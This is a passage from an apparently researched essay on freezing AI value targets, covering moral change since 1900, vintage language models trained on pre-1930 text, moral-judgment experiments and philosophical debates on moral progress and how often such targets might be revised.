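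English law punished sex between men with up to life imprisonment and ignored sex between women. American states had similar laws against sodomy. France had abolished its sodomy law in 1791, so a developer working from French statutes would have reached a different verdict, whatever the French public thought. In Germany, where sex between men was a crime, the physician Magnus Hirschfeld started a petition for repeal in 1897. August Bebel, who led the Social Democrats, spoke for it in parliament the next year.

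The 1900 census counted about 1.75 million American children aged 10 to 15 in paid work, or 18% of the age group, and several Southern states with large textile mills had no minimum age for mill work. But the platform of the Republicans, who won that year's election, called for a higher age limit for child labour. A snapshot of that platform would have aged better than a snapshot of employers' practice.

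Parents in both countries could hit their children, and nearly all teachers could hit their pupils, as long as a court would consider the force reasonable. New Jersey had banned hitting pupils in 1867 and France in 1887, but no major party took up the cause. In 1979 Sweden became the first country to forbid parents to hit their children. About 70 countries now have such a ban, but the United States does not. In the 2014 General Social Survey, about seven in ten Americans agreed that a child sometimes needs a "good, hard spanking".

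| Question | Position in law, Britain and the United States, 1900 | Since then | Who already opposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women voting in national elections | Not allowed, except in four American states | Flipped (United States 1920, Britain 1918–28) | Suffrage societies, socialists, many members of Parliament |
| Married women owning property | Allowed | Holds | Few by 1900 |
| Colonial rule | Allowed | Flipped (mostly 1945–75) | American Democrats, independence movements |
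| Racial segregation | Allowed in the United States | Flipped (1954–65) | Black Americans, some white Republicans |
| Sex between men | A crime | Flipped (England 1967, all American states by 2003) | A few writers and physicians |
| Children under 14 in factories | Allowed in Britain and many American states | Flipped (Britain 1920, United States 1938) | Trade unions, reformers, the Republican platform |
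| Parents hitting children | Allowed | Holds in the United States, flipped in about 70 countries | Very few |
| Owning slaves | A crime or legally void | Holds | Few in either country |

Five of the eight verdicts have flipped. That says little about how fast values change in general, because hindsight picked most of these topics.

People were already campaigning against all five verdicts that flipped. A snapshot that included minority views would have contained the positions that later won, but also a great many that lost. The Prohibition Party, which wanted to ban alcohol, won about 1.5% of the American vote in 1900, more than twice Debs's share. Nobody could have worked out from those two percentages that women's suffrage would last and prohibition would not.

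### Causes that rose and fell after 1900

Americans wrote a ban on alcohol into their constitution in 1919 and repealed it in 1933. Sterilisation under eugenics, a movement to improve human heredity by controlling who had children, lasted longer and did far more harm. In 1900 no government had a law for sterilising people whom officials judged unfit, so a snapshot from that year would have left the question out.

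Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilisation law in 1907. The Supreme Court upheld Virginia's law in 1927 by eight votes to one. In a 1937 poll for the magazine *Fortune*, about two-thirds of Americans favoured compulsory sterilisation of "mental defectives". American states sterilised more than 60,000 people, and Nazi Germany about 400,000. Most of the American programmes ended in the 1960s and 1970s.

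Neither the law of 1900 nor the law of today provides for eugenic sterilisation, so comparing the two would show no change. A developer who revised the 1900 snapshot in 1937, using the best poll available, would have added support for sterilisation and later had to remove it. Public support for the death penalty similarly rose and fell after 1960.

The developer also could not have told from the supporters of eugenics that the cause would fail. Many eugenicists thought of themselves as progressive reformers, and some also campaigned for women's votes or against child labour.

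### Whose values went on record

In 1900 about 14 million of 76 million Americans voted, or 18%. In Britain about 6.7 million of roughly 41 million people were on the electoral register, or 16%. Many of the rest were children, as they would be today, but the rest also included nearly all women, many poorer British men and most Black Southerners. Louisiana had about 130,000 registered Black voters in 1896 and about 5,000 in 1900, after it adopted a new constitution. A snapshot of Louisiana's election results would have recorded white opinion as the opinion of the whole state.

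The people most affected by colonial rule had even less say. Britain governed close to 300 million people in India who had no vote for the Parliament that ruled them. Some colonial subjects did put their views on record. In July 1900 delegates from Africa, the Caribbean and the United States met in London for the first Pan-African Conference and asked Britain to give its Black colonies self-government as soon as it could. There were only a few dozen delegates, and no government programme of that year reflects their request.

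Published text covers more people than the electoral register, including women and some colonial subjects, but it also leaves people out. About 45% of Black Americans aged ten or over could not write in 1900. Governments also stopped some views from reaching print. In 1898 a London bookseller, George Bedborough, pleaded guilty to obscenity for selling Havelock Ellis's *Sexual Inversion*, which argued that homosexuality was not a disease or a crime. English publishers then had good reason to turn down similar books, so the printed record from 1900 makes opinion on homosexuality look more uniform than it was.

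Even people who got into print disagreed. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can write as people in particular positions did between 1831 and 1930. One question is how central the British official Thomas Babington Macaulay was to Western education in India. In 1882 a commission appointed by the colonial government credited him with the decisive influence. In 1922 Baman Das Basu, an Indian physician and nationalist, wrote that Indians had started it themselves and had founded the Hindu College long before Macaulay's memorandum. A snapshot of "attitudes to British rule" that kept only one of these authentic answers would have been one-sided. Underwood and colleagues make the general point that people in 1876 differed from one another as much as people do in 2026.

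### Language models trained on old text

Old printed text can also be used for a more direct test. A vintage model is a language model trained only on text written before a stated year. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, credit the phrase to Owain Evans. Researchers can ask such a model questions that nobody asked at the time, which they can't do with a statute or a newspaper.

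Three of these models have cutoffs around the right period. Michael Hla trained GPT-1900 on text from before 1900. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, whose training text stops just before the First World War. Levine and colleagues built talkie-1930, whose training text stops at the end of 1930. Luo and colleagues tested the historical knowledge of all three by describing events from before each model's cutoff and asking what each event was and when it took place. They counted an answer as correct only if it had the right year and some real information.

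| Model | Cutoff | Parameters | Training text | Earlier events recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 22 billion tokens | 5.6% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens | 6.2% |
| talkie-1930 | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 34.5% |

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and a token is a word or part of a word. The figures are for the version of each model tuned to answer questions, or the better of two such versions for TypewriterLM. The two models closest to 1900 are unreliable about the history of their own time, which is a reason to be careful with anything else they produce about it.

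None of these models is really a snapshot of one year. TypewriterLM's training text runs from 1700 to 1913, and most of it dates from the nineteenth century. It therefore mixes decades when Americans could own slaves with decades when they could not, and nothing in the training favours the later view except that there may be more text on that side. Almost 98% of the text comes from books in Harvard's libraries, mostly American ones. Luo and colleagues say that the model reflects "one possible 1913 worldview". Levine and colleagues chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff for talkie-1930 because works up to that date are out of copyright in the United States. That is three decades after 1900, and women had won the vote by then. The training text also includes case law, so it may well contain the Supreme Court's opinion on sterilisation.

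Some later text gets in despite the filters. TypewriterLM could describe the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which outlawed much of the segregation in the table above. Luo and colleagues traced this to a journal that began before 1913, because a library had catalogued all its volumes under its starting year. An earlier, smaller version of talkie could name the laws Franklin Roosevelt signed as president, and the current one has some information about the Second World War and the United Nations. Such leaks seem to be rare. In Luo and colleagues' test, no model showed knowledge of more than 0.9% of the events after its cutoff, even by a looser standard that did not require the right year. But leaked attitudes are harder to recognise than leaked facts, and they warn that their test can't detect social values from after 1913.

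Training such a model to hold a conversation can also introduce present-day influences. Levine and colleagues first tuned talkie-1930 on question-and-answer pairs taken from old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then had a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade its replies, which they acknowledge inevitably shapes its behaviour in anachronistic ways. After this stage, the first attempt wrote in bulleted lists. Luo and colleagues avoided the problem by building TypewriterLM's example answers only from words in the original documents plus a short list of function words. *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, Hla's model card, describes the opposite choice for moral purposes. After further training on physics texts from before 1905, he tuned that version on 32,489 conversations labelled "safe subset, no opinions". GPT-1900 is the closest of the three models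 to 1900, but this version is probably the least useful for finding out what anyone then thought was wrong.

Poor scanning limits all of them. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old pages got only 30% of the benefit of one trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%.

A snapshot in a different language gives a different set of values for the same years. Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, trained small models on 3.1 billion words of Polish published between 1800 and 1918, mostly in periodicals, and warns that they reproduce the prejudices of the period, including antisemitic statements. Poland had no state in 1900 and Warsaw was under the Russian emperor's law, so Polish newspapers are a better guide to Polish opinion than any statute. But they poorly represent the large Jewish population of Polish cities, many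 of whom wrote in Yiddish or Hebrew and would appear in a Polish corpus mainly as others described them.

Modern models can imitate the period too, and by some measures they do it better. Underwood and colleagues scored models on 866 questions drawn from 187 old texts. The untuned talkie-1930 was best at assigning high probability to what people of the time had written. But when the models had to write their own answers in the manner of a given writer, the tuned talkie scored 32.9 out of 100 and GPT-5.6 scored 71.7. An authentic answer would average 90. Underwood and colleagues also noticed that modern models exaggerate whatever departs from present-day norms, so that women in their imitation nineteenth-century fiction become implausibly pious. A modern model's snapshot of 1900 would therefore probably look further from the present than the real 1900 was. Mastroianni and Dana found the same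 mistake in people's memories of past opinion.

### Twelve moral sentences

The most direct comparison so far is *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, September 2026), in which talkie-1930 and GPT-5.5, a recent OpenAI model, completed the same twelve sentences. The sentences covered married women's paid work, contraception, the death penalty, hitting children, euthanasia, abortion, interracial marriage, premarital sex, same-sex relations, women in high political office, police permits for buying guns, and whether an openly gay person should teach.

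Each sentence began as an old survey question, eight from Gallup polls of 1936 to 1969 and four from the General Social Survey. The researchers removed any moral vocabulary and left a blank for the verdict. Gallup's question about whether a married woman should earn money if her husband can support her became a statement that her taking a paying job is "blank". The model filled the blank with one word and gave a reason of at most twelve words. The researchers ran each sentence 25 times and chose one of the actual answers, favouring the side the model had taken most often. They changed some wording because the model knew only old English usage. For example, talkie-1930 treated a woman "ending a pregnancy" as childbirth, so they added "deliberately".

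The two models gave opposite answers on ten of the twelve sentences. The talkie-1930 model called marriage between a man and a woman of different races "unsuccessful, because differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage". It called striking or spanking a child who misbehaves "justifiable, because it prevents him from doing worse". It called the death penalty for murder justifiable too, reasoning that no punishment could be too severe for so dreadful a crime.

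Ten out of twelve should not be read as a rate of moral change, because Yakura and colleagues looked for contested questions and chose the General Social Survey items from a list ranked by how far opinion had moved. They describe the set as a sample of contested positions, not a neutral one. Some of the answers were also mixed. On hitting children and on euthanasia, talkie-1930 gave opposing answers in different runs, and GPT-5.5 gave no real position in 94 of 300 runs before the researchers restricted it to two options.

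GPT-5.5 is also a poor stand-in for the public of 2026, and some participants in the study complained of its liberal bias. On two of the three subjects with a published answer, talkie-1930 is not far from a large part of today's public. Most Americans still accepted spanking in 2014, and they remain split on the death penalty. Only its answer on interracial marriage is far from current opinion.

Yakura and colleagues compared the eight sentences that came from Gallup with the oldest poll on each subject, and talkie-1930 agreed with the majority on five. Without abortion, which they had reason to exclude because the only early poll was about Sherri Finkbine's case, it agreed on five of seven. Neither result is strong. Coin tosses would match the majority on five or more of the eight 36% of the time (93 of 256 possible outcomes). The polls were also taken 6 to 39 years after the model's last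 text, so a mismatch could mean that the model was wrong about its own period or that opinion changed in between.

Yakura and colleagues warn that talking to such a model does not establish what people at the time believed. They describe it as an extension of what people wrote and what libraries kept, which leaves out most everyday speech and most people on the margins. They compare it with one modern model of a very different size and design, so some of the disagreement may come from those differences rather than the date. A fairer test would use the twin that talkie's makers also released, which has the same architecture but was trained on modern web text. They provide it for this kind of comparison, according to talkie-lm's model page, *talkie 13b*.

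The sentences were part of an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned 240 adults in the United States and Britain to one of the two models and asked them to guess how it would complete four of the sentences. Before and after the task, participants rated on a seven-point scale how much people 100 years ago had valued being kind, honest, nice and good. The rating fell from 5.49 to 4.66 in the talkie-1930 group, but only from 5.54 to 5.39 in the GPT-5.5 group. Participants' ratings of people today barely changed.

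The participants had read the model's judgments on subjects such as race, sex and the position of women, but had learned nothing about how honest people were in 1930. When they could ask the model anything, they mostly asked about those subjects too. Yakura and colleagues accept that this may explain part of the drop.

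## Whether a changed attitude shows the snapshot was wrong

In 1937 most Americans favoured compulsory eugenic sterilisation, so a system that still followed the American law of 1900 would have been out of step with them. Hardly anyone now thinks they were right. People usually worry that frozen values contain moral mistakes which a powerful system would go on making, but staleness doesn't measure mistakes. An old verdict can be better than the one that replaced it. And if eating animals is a grave wrong, a snapshot taken this morning contains that mistake even though its staleness is zero.

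Surveys alone therefore can't show that a frozen target is wrong. Getting from changed attitudes to mistakes takes a separate argument.

### The argument from past mistakes

The philosopher Evan Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, gives a careful version of it. He argues that Western societies, and the United States in particular, are probably committing some enormous wrong without knowing it. Applied to a value snapshot, the argument runs:

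1. Almost every past society approved of some grave wrong that it did not recognise as wrong.
2. Present society resembles those societies in the ways that matter.
3. Present society therefore probably approves of some grave wrong too, and a snapshot of its values would include it.

Williams calls a wrong "grave" only if the harm is closer to death or slavery than to insult, much of society shares the responsibility, and the scale is something like a million victims a year. He also assumes moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. A relativist can reject the whole argument, because under relativism a snapshot can go out of date but can't be mistaken.

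Even someone who doubts that there are moral facts may be able to say that a snapshot contains mistakes. Holden Karnofsky, on his blog Cold Takes, looks for ethical choices that will still look good after people's ethics have improved, not merely changed. He counts a change as an improvement if the reader would credit it to better knowledge, better reasoning or some other good reason. By that standard, an attitude is a mistake if the people who hold it would give it up after learning more and thinking harder.

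Williams also reaches his conclusion without using history. Suppose someone is 95% confident in each of 15 independent propositions, such as that neither the number of Americans in prison nor legal abortion is a moral catastrophe. They should be only about 46% confident (0.95¹⁵) that all 15 are true, so they should think it slightly more likely than not that at least one is false.

The chance that at least one of the 15 possible catastrophes is real depends on how the propositions are related. Some exclude each other, since a country can't punish the same criminals both too harshly and too leniently. If all 15 excluded each other, the chance would be 15 × 5%, or 75%. But if the 15 judgments came in five groups of three, and the judgments in each group were either all right or all wrong, the chance would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. Several of Williams's examples do share a foundation, such as a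 belief about which beings matter morally. He expects the full list to be much longer than 15, which raises the chance.

Caution doesn't protect a snapshot from mistakes of this kind, because avoiding one mistake often risks making the opposite one. If fetuses have the same right to life as adults, the United States has allowed about a million killings a year for decades. If they don't, American culture may be pressing a similar number of women into raising children they didn't plan to have. Americans also slaughter about 100 million pigs a year. If a pig is a hundredth as conscious as a person, and the wrong of killing is proportional to consciousness, that is equivalent to killing a million people a year.

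### Judging the past by the present

People judge that past societies made grave mistakes by present standards, and by those standards the present would look better however it had come about. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?*, points out that people who accept the mainstream morality of their own time will naturally find it closer to correct than earlier moralities. Someone who grew up with Spartan warrior values would think that modern societies went wrong.

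He imagines a culture's values as positions on 26 scales, each running from −1 to +1, that shift at random over time. The arithmetic of random walks shows why this would look like progress. If there are $n$ scales and each moves by a typical step of $\sigma$ per decade, the expected squared distance between the values of decade $t$ and those of the present decade $T$ is

$$E\left[\lVert x_T-x_t\rVert^2\right]=n\sigma^2(T-t)$$

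Suppose a society's values are measured on 26 scales, and its position on each scale moves 0.1 up or down at random every decade. Ignoring the ends of the scales, the typical distance from the present is 2.3 for the values of two hundred years ago, 1.6 for a hundred, 1.1 for fifty and 0.5 for ten. People looking back would see each generation come closer to their own views, though nothing had improved.

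*Value evolution*, a post on the rationalist forum LessWrong, challenges anyone who regards history as evidence of moral progress to describe how a whole society could come to think the values of several centuries earlier were better, and go on thinking so for a hundred years without adopting them. If this could not happen, people's preference for their own values is no evidence that those values improved.

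Random change doesn't weaken Williams's conclusion, though. If there are moral truths and values change without regard to them, the values of 2026 are no likelier to be near the truth than those of 1500, and a snapshot taken now is at least as likely to contain a grave mistake as one taken then. Random change does undermine the hope that revision will help, because each revision would replace old mistakes with new ones of about the same size. A developer who believed this would still have a reason to update the target, because people generally prefer to live under their own values, but couldn't claim that updating made it more correct.

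Schwitzgebel suggests a way to tell whether societies are slowly learning what is right or their values are wandering at random. If societies are learning, they should move towards particular values and tend to keep them. If their values are wandering, no value should be hard to leave, and trends should be temporary and go in both directions. The abolition of slavery looks like learning, since almost no state that abolished slavery has legalised it again. American opinion on the death penalty, which has swung back and forth since 1960, looks more like wandering. Forty years of the World Values Survey can't settle which is right, because Schwitzgebel allows that a random trend could last for decades or centuries within one culture. He thinks a proper test would need many cultures over at least several centuries.

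Williams, who says he is not a historian, also picks examples on which opinion has changed, at least in the West: crusaders, inquisitors, slave owners and men who stoned their wives and daughters. These examples exaggerate how much of a snapshot is likely to be wrong, but his argument requires only one grave mistake per society. In a basket of 100 equally weighted questions, a complete reversal on slavery would add only 0.01 to the staleness, so a snapshot with a low score could still contain a catastrophic mistake.

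### Whether the present is different

Williams gives two reasons to doubt that modern societies, with their science, mass schooling and votes for nearly all adults, have settled most of the large moral questions. The first is that the Romans also congratulated themselves on being civilised, because they had abolished human sacrifice, while they went on crucifying people and keeping slaves. The second is that the first generation to get everything right will probably have had parents who got nearly everything right, whereas his own parents grew up when people took racial segregation for granted.

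Past moral mistakes are good evidence that we haven't got everything right, but weaker evidence that we are making a mistake as large as slavery. Some causes of the old mistakes have faded, because adults who suffer under a law can now usually vote or complain in public. The mistakes that remain are more likely to involve beings who can't complain, such as animals, infants and people not yet born, or questions nobody has raised.

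Some people would dispute that progress means caring about more beings. Gwern Branwen's essay *Narrowing Circle* criticizes the philosopher Peter Singer's book *The Expanding Circle*, which describes moral concern spreading from the family to the nation, to humanity and finally to animals. Branwen argues that modern people have also stopped giving moral weight to many things their ancestors revered, such as gods, sacred animals and the dead, and don't count this as narrowing because they think there was nothing there to care about. They may be right about gods, but the claim that the circle has expanded then depends on present beliefs about who belongs in it.

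### The case for an older anchor

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks that much recent moral change is worse than random. In *Our Big Oops*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he compares culture to a car that stays on the road only if the driver reacts quickly enough for its speed. Three hundred years ago the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures that changed slowly. War, famine and disease destroyed the ones whose habits served them badly, and neighbours replaced them. The world economy now doubles in less than twenty years, cultures have merged into nearly one, and they hardly ever die. Activists push for large changes that have little to do with survival. Hanson concludes that norms are drifting in directions that will eventually shrink the civilisation that holds them. His clearest example is low birth rates.

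Hanson's cultural drift argument depends on selection between cultures mattering more than selection among habits within a culture. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a summary of a 2024 talk by Hanson, begins with this premise and draws an analogy with biological species.

Hanson also doubts that new norms are right just because they feel right. In *Your Conscience Is Not a Moral Oracle* he argues that conscience comes mainly from genes, parents and teachers, so its support for a view is evidence only that the view has survived for some time, and fast change weakens even that evidence. According to *Moral Compromise*, when he spoke to 75 teenagers about cultural drift, their most common objection was that they didn't want to question the morals they had grown up with, on subjects including slavery and gender equality. On his account, their horror at the idea reflects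 their upbringing and doesn't show that those morals are right.

If Hanson is right, a developer should prefer an older snapshot to a newer one, at least on norms that changed quickly. He does not recommend this. Elsewhere on Overcoming Bias he doubts that people could return to inherited morals without also returning to a low-technology world of small, separate cultures. In *Beware Moral Fashion* he proposes what is in effect a frozen target with a single item, a government tied to one constant long-term goal, such as how soon humanity reaches the stars, with betting markets to judge which policies serve it.

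The weak point in the case for an older anchor is its standard. Hanson judges morals by whether the cultures that hold them last and grow, and a practice can pass that test while being terrible for many of the people who live under it. Slavery, for example, lasted for thousands of years in societies all over the world. Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?* raises the same difficulty for the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that traditions often hold the results of generations of trial and error even when nobody can explain them. That is a good reason to keep a traditional way of preparing a poisonous root, but a much poorer reason to keep a tradition about who may own whom, because the people harmed by it had no say in whether it continued.

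### Learning, wealth or conformity

The philosopher Michael Huemer argues the opposite in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*. He says that values have become more liberal over millennia, in almost every country and on issues as different as war, torture and women's suffrage. He argues that the best explanation is that liberal values are correct and people are slowly discovering this.

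Hanson replied in Overcoming Bias' *Testing Moral Progress* that steady trends are not what learning looks like. Someone who reasons well can't predict the direction in which evidence will move them. If a woman is 60% confident that an act is wrong and expects to be about 70% confident next year, she should be 70% confident already. In symbols, where $p_t$ is her confidence at time $t$,

$$E[p_{t+1}\mid p_t]=p_t$$

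so a record of ideal learning would look like a random walk, and Huemer's long trend would count against him.

That reply seems too strong for whole populations. Cohort replacement can take fifty years. If every 20-year-old in 1980 had learned something true, average opinion would have moved predictably toward it for decades, even though no individual was reasoning badly.

Hanson's other explanation, that wealth causes the change, is harder to answer. Rich countries tend to hold the values that Huemer wants to explain, countries acquire them as they get richer, and a sudden jump in wealth brings a jump in the values. Within a country, however, richer people don't hold them more than poorer people do. Hanson thinks that wealth leaves nothing for moral discovery to explain. In *Staying Like Foragers*, on Overcoming Bias, he suggests that prosperity lets people return to the egalitarian habits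 of the hunting bands from which farmers descended. He asked three language models to list 100 cultural changes in the West in each of four periods, and to classify them as moves towards a forager or a farmer way of life. Of the changes the models could classify, the share towards foragers was 37% for 1400 to 1726, 59% for 1726 to 1826, 65% for 1826 to 1926 and 89% for 1926 to 2026.

The same models chose the changes and scored them, so the scores are weak evidence of what a historian who didn't know the theory would find. Even if the scores are right, they don't show that the changes were mistakes. Wealth also leads countries to do more astronomy, and that doesn't make the astronomy wrong. The answer for attitudes depends on whether security lets people respond to reasons they had previously ignored, or just makes some attitudes more comfortable.

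Social pressure raises the same doubt. Scientific American's *Our shifting moral landscape* describes the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's view that practices such as foot-binding lost support when their defenders met outsiders who found them backward, and suggests that pressure alone completed the change. Such pressure would work equally well against a good practice. A post on the blog Slate Star Codex imagines a slaveholder who moves to the present and soon stops supporting slavery, though he learns few new facts. He had probably learned something if he kept his new opinion after going home, and had only been conforming if he returned to the old one.

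### Changes with a better claim to be corrections

The history of a change in attitude can show whether it had a cause that tends to remove mistakes, even though nobody can run the slaveholder experiment. Philosophers who defend moral progress mostly point to three such causes: hearing people whom a society had excluded, correcting factual errors, and applying principles consistently.

Philip Kitcher, in *The Ethical Project* (2011), treats ethics as something people invented to deal with their failures to respond to one another's needs. He thinks moral questions should go to a discussion that represents everyone affected, in which no one relies on false factual beliefs and each person takes the others' wishes seriously. An attitude that most people hold only because some of those affected were left out of the discussion has a defect that even a relativist can recognise. A snapshot of Louisiana's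 election results in 1900 would have had this defect, because the state had disenfranchised most Black voters.

False factual beliefs can do as much harm as bad principles. Williams compares two antisemites who call for genocide. One thinks it is the just punishment for rejecting Jesus, and the other believes that all Jews belong to a conspiracy against civilisation. Williams thinks they are about equally guilty, but only the second man's view depends on a claim that evidence could refute. Much of eugenics also relied on testable claims, crude ones about the inheritance of poverty and crime. A snapshot of moral verdicts records the conclusions without the factual premises behind them, so a system that follows it cannot notice when a premise turns out to be false.

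Factual beliefs can also help explain reversals. Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell argue that hostility to outsiders is an evolved response to threats such as disease and competition between groups, and that a false belief in a threat is enough to trigger it. If attitudes to a minority harden because of a rumour about disease, the later attitude is no improvement on the earlier one. Buchanan and Powell also count it as progress when people drop a prohibition that was never justified, but they warn that the extra freedom doesn't prove the prohibition was unjustified. This leaves the argument over sexual morality open.

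The change in American opinion on marriage between Black and white people has the strongest claim to be a correction. It came after Black Southerners regained the vote and scientific racism collapsed, and it extended a constitutional promise of equality made in 1868. The change in attitudes to same-sex relations also qualifies, for at least two reasons. Gay people began to speak openly, and American psychiatrists stopped classifying homosexuality as a disorder in 1973. Support for the death penalty, by contrast, rose and fell roughly as violent crime did, which looks more like a response to circumstances than a discovery. No obvious new fact or newly heard group explains the recent fall in acceptance of same-sex marriage, though the fall is too recent to judge with much confidence.

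### What the principles of 1900 already condemned

On several questions, people in 1900 held principles that condemned their own practices, so a developer could have frozen the principles and avoided many of the mistakes. The Fourteenth Amendment had promised every person the equal protection of the laws, and Justice John Marshall Harlan cited the Constitution in his lone dissent from the 1896 ruling on segregated railway carriages. The Democratic platform of 1900 attacked American rule in the Philippines by calling any government without the consent of the governed a tyranny. Women had used the same argument on their own behalf since 1848, when a convention at Seneca Falls in New York rewrote the Declaration of Independence to say that all men and women are created equal.

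A system that applied the principle of consent of the governed without exceptions would have given the vote to women, Black Southerners and Filipinos decades before the law did. Most people now would call that correct, but most voters in 1900 would have seen it as a malfunction and switched the system off. To keep it running, the people who froze the principle would have had to accept conclusions they hated.

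Principles don't specify who or what they cover, either. Harlan wrote in the same dissent that the white race was dominant in America and would probably remain so, and he described the Chinese as a race so different that the country didn't allow its members to become citizens. People in 1900 also held conflicting principles. John Stuart Mill had argued in 1859 that society may restrain people only to prevent harm to others, which would have permitted sex between men, while most churches taught that it was a sin. A snapshot would have contained both principles and no rule for choosing between them. Many educated people of the time also accepted the principle that society should improve its hereditary stock, and a system could have reasoned from it to compulsory sterilisation seven years before Indiana adopted the practice.

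Freezing principles therefore helps most when the system can still update its facts and its view of who counts, and when people can overrule its conclusions. Williams draws the same lesson from constitutional law. In 1861 Congress passed the Corwin Amendment, which would have barred the federal government from abolishing slavery and prevented any later amendment from changing this. It was never ratified. Williams thinks that even defenders of slavery should have opposed it, since they might turn out to be wrong. He also criticises the amendment that prohibited alcohol, because it wrote the ban into the Constitution instead of giving Congress the power to pass one. Legislators with first-hand experience of the ban then needed a supermajority to remove it. He prefers laws that expire unless people who have lived under them vote to keep them.

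### Change and noise in one person's answers

A developer has to know that people changed their minds before deciding whether the change was a correction. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) measured how much a person's moral judgments vary over a few days. Participants saw descriptions of two imaginary patients and chose which should receive the only available kidney. Each description gave eight facts, including the patient's number of dependent children, the years of life the transplant would add, the time spent waiting, and whether the patient had committed violent crimes.

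The study had up to five sessions of 60 comparisons each, about 45 hours apart. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks, and 132 completed all five. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the facts and patients reordered each time so that people wouldn't remember them. Someone who completed all five sessions judged each of the six cases ten times in a little over eight days.

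On average, people departed from their usual choice between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the case. They were most consistent when seven facts favoured one patient and one favoured the other. Someone who answered the same case ten times by tossing a coin would depart from their more common answer about 38% of the time, about twice the rate for people on the hardest cases.

Keswani and colleagues also fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session and checked how well the models agreed across sessions. Agreement fell slightly as the time between sessions grew (correlation −0.12). They then split the sample at the median on the stability of people's answers and of their models. Both were relatively stable for 147 people and relatively unstable for 153. Another 49 people had stable answers but a shifting model, and 55 had shifting answers but a stable model.

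People with stable answers tended to rely on fewer facts as the sessions went on. They may have been working out what mattered to them, in which case an AI should follow their later answers, or they may have been tired, in which case it should follow the earlier ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which from a record of choices, and need to ask people for their reasons.

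The instability made people harder to predict. Models trained on one person's answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the group that was unstable on both measures than for the group that was stable on both. The gap was 5 points for a version of GPT-2, an early language model, that the researchers trained on pooled answers, though it did worse than the individual models for everyone. In three of four tests on the most unstable group, errors increased with the number of questions since training. But the study lasted days and asked lay people to decide imaginary cases, so it provides little evidence about how moral views change over years.

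This kind of noise affects a snapshot of one person very differently from a snapshot of a population. If a person answers against their real leaning with probability $e$, two of their answers to the same question will disagree $2e(1-e)$ of the time, which is 32% when $e$ is 0.2. A system fitted to that person would look out of date within days, though the person's view was the same. Now suppose that a share $p$ of a population really favours something. The share that says so is

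$$p(1-e)+(1-p)e=p+e(1-2p)$$

If 70% favour it and $e$ is 0.2, a poll will show 62% now and 62% in ten years, apart from sampling error. Steady noise therefore creates no trend, but it makes a real one look smaller. If true support rose to 80%, the poll would show 68%, a rise of 6 points when the true rise was 10.

A change in the level of noise could look like a trend. If $e$ rose from 0.06 to 0.2 because people had begun to answer less carefully, measured support would fall from about 68% to 62% even if nobody changed their mind. That might matter for a small recent movement, such as a six-point fall in an American poll, but it can't explain the ninety-point rise in approval of interracial marriage.

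### Blocking change as a harm

Keswani and colleagues want AI systems to follow legitimate changes in people's moral preferences and ignore arbitrary ones. Nora Ammann, an AI safety researcher, argues that obstructing legitimate change can wrong people even if their old values weren't mistaken. Someone who takes up music hoping to learn to love it is trying to change what they value, and a society that arbitrarily prevented this would take away part of their freedom to shape their own life. She also draws on Mill, who thought that people had so often been wrong about what is valuable that they should protect their ability to change their minds. That is close to Williams's argument, but it leads to a right to revise one's values rather than a list of suspected errors.

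Ammann thinks that a system could obstruct change without forbidding anything. Writing values down precisely draws attention to what the written form captures. Schools that grade students pay less attention to curiosity, which doesn't appear in the grade. An employer who reads job applications may discover from an unusual candidate that the firm needs something its criteria left out. If an AI ranks candidates by those criteria, it will filter that person out, and the firm will never learn that its criteria were incomplete. A frozen value snapshot is also a precise statement, but it covers far more of life. The more decisions people left to an AI that follows it, the fewer chances they would have to notice what it lacked.

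Her argument still needs a way to tell legitimate change from manipulation, since people's values also change when an advertiser or a chatbot wears them down. One could also reply that people have a few basic values they would never want to lose, and that only their opinions about how to serve those values should change. If so, a developer could safely freeze the basic values and let everything else change. That would work if people could reliably say which values were basic, but many white Americans in 1900 would have included racial segregation.

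## From a rate of change to a date for revising the target

The refresh interval is the longest time a developer can leave a snapshot unrevised before its staleness passes a chosen tolerance. If opinion moves at a steady pace, the calculation is one division:

$$\text{refresh interval} = \frac{\text{tolerance}}{\text{annual rate of change}}$$

Suppose a developer will accept an error of ten points on a yes-or-no question (a distance of 0.10). American support for same-sex marriage rose by 1.7 points a year between 1996 and 2022, so a snapshot of it would have stayed within that error for about six years (10 ÷ 1.7). American acceptance of suicide has risen by about 0.3 points a year since 2001, and at that rate a snapshot would stay within the error for about 33 years.

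| Attitude | Points a year | Interval at 10 points | Interval at 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican support for same-sex marriage, 2022–26 | 4.5 | 2 years | 1 year |
| American support for same-sex marriage, 1996–2022 | 1.7 | 6 years | 3 years |
| American approval of interracial marriage, 1958–2021 | 1.4 | 7 years | 4 years |
| Spanish condemnation of homosexuality, early 1980s to 2017–22 | 1.3 | 8 years | 4 years |
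| Average of the eight scored questions in the 1960 basket | 0.7 | 14 years | 7 years |
| Average of nine issues on Gallup's list, 2001–25 | 0.4 | 25 years | 12 years |
| American acceptance of suicide, 2001–25 | 0.3 | 33 years | 17 years |

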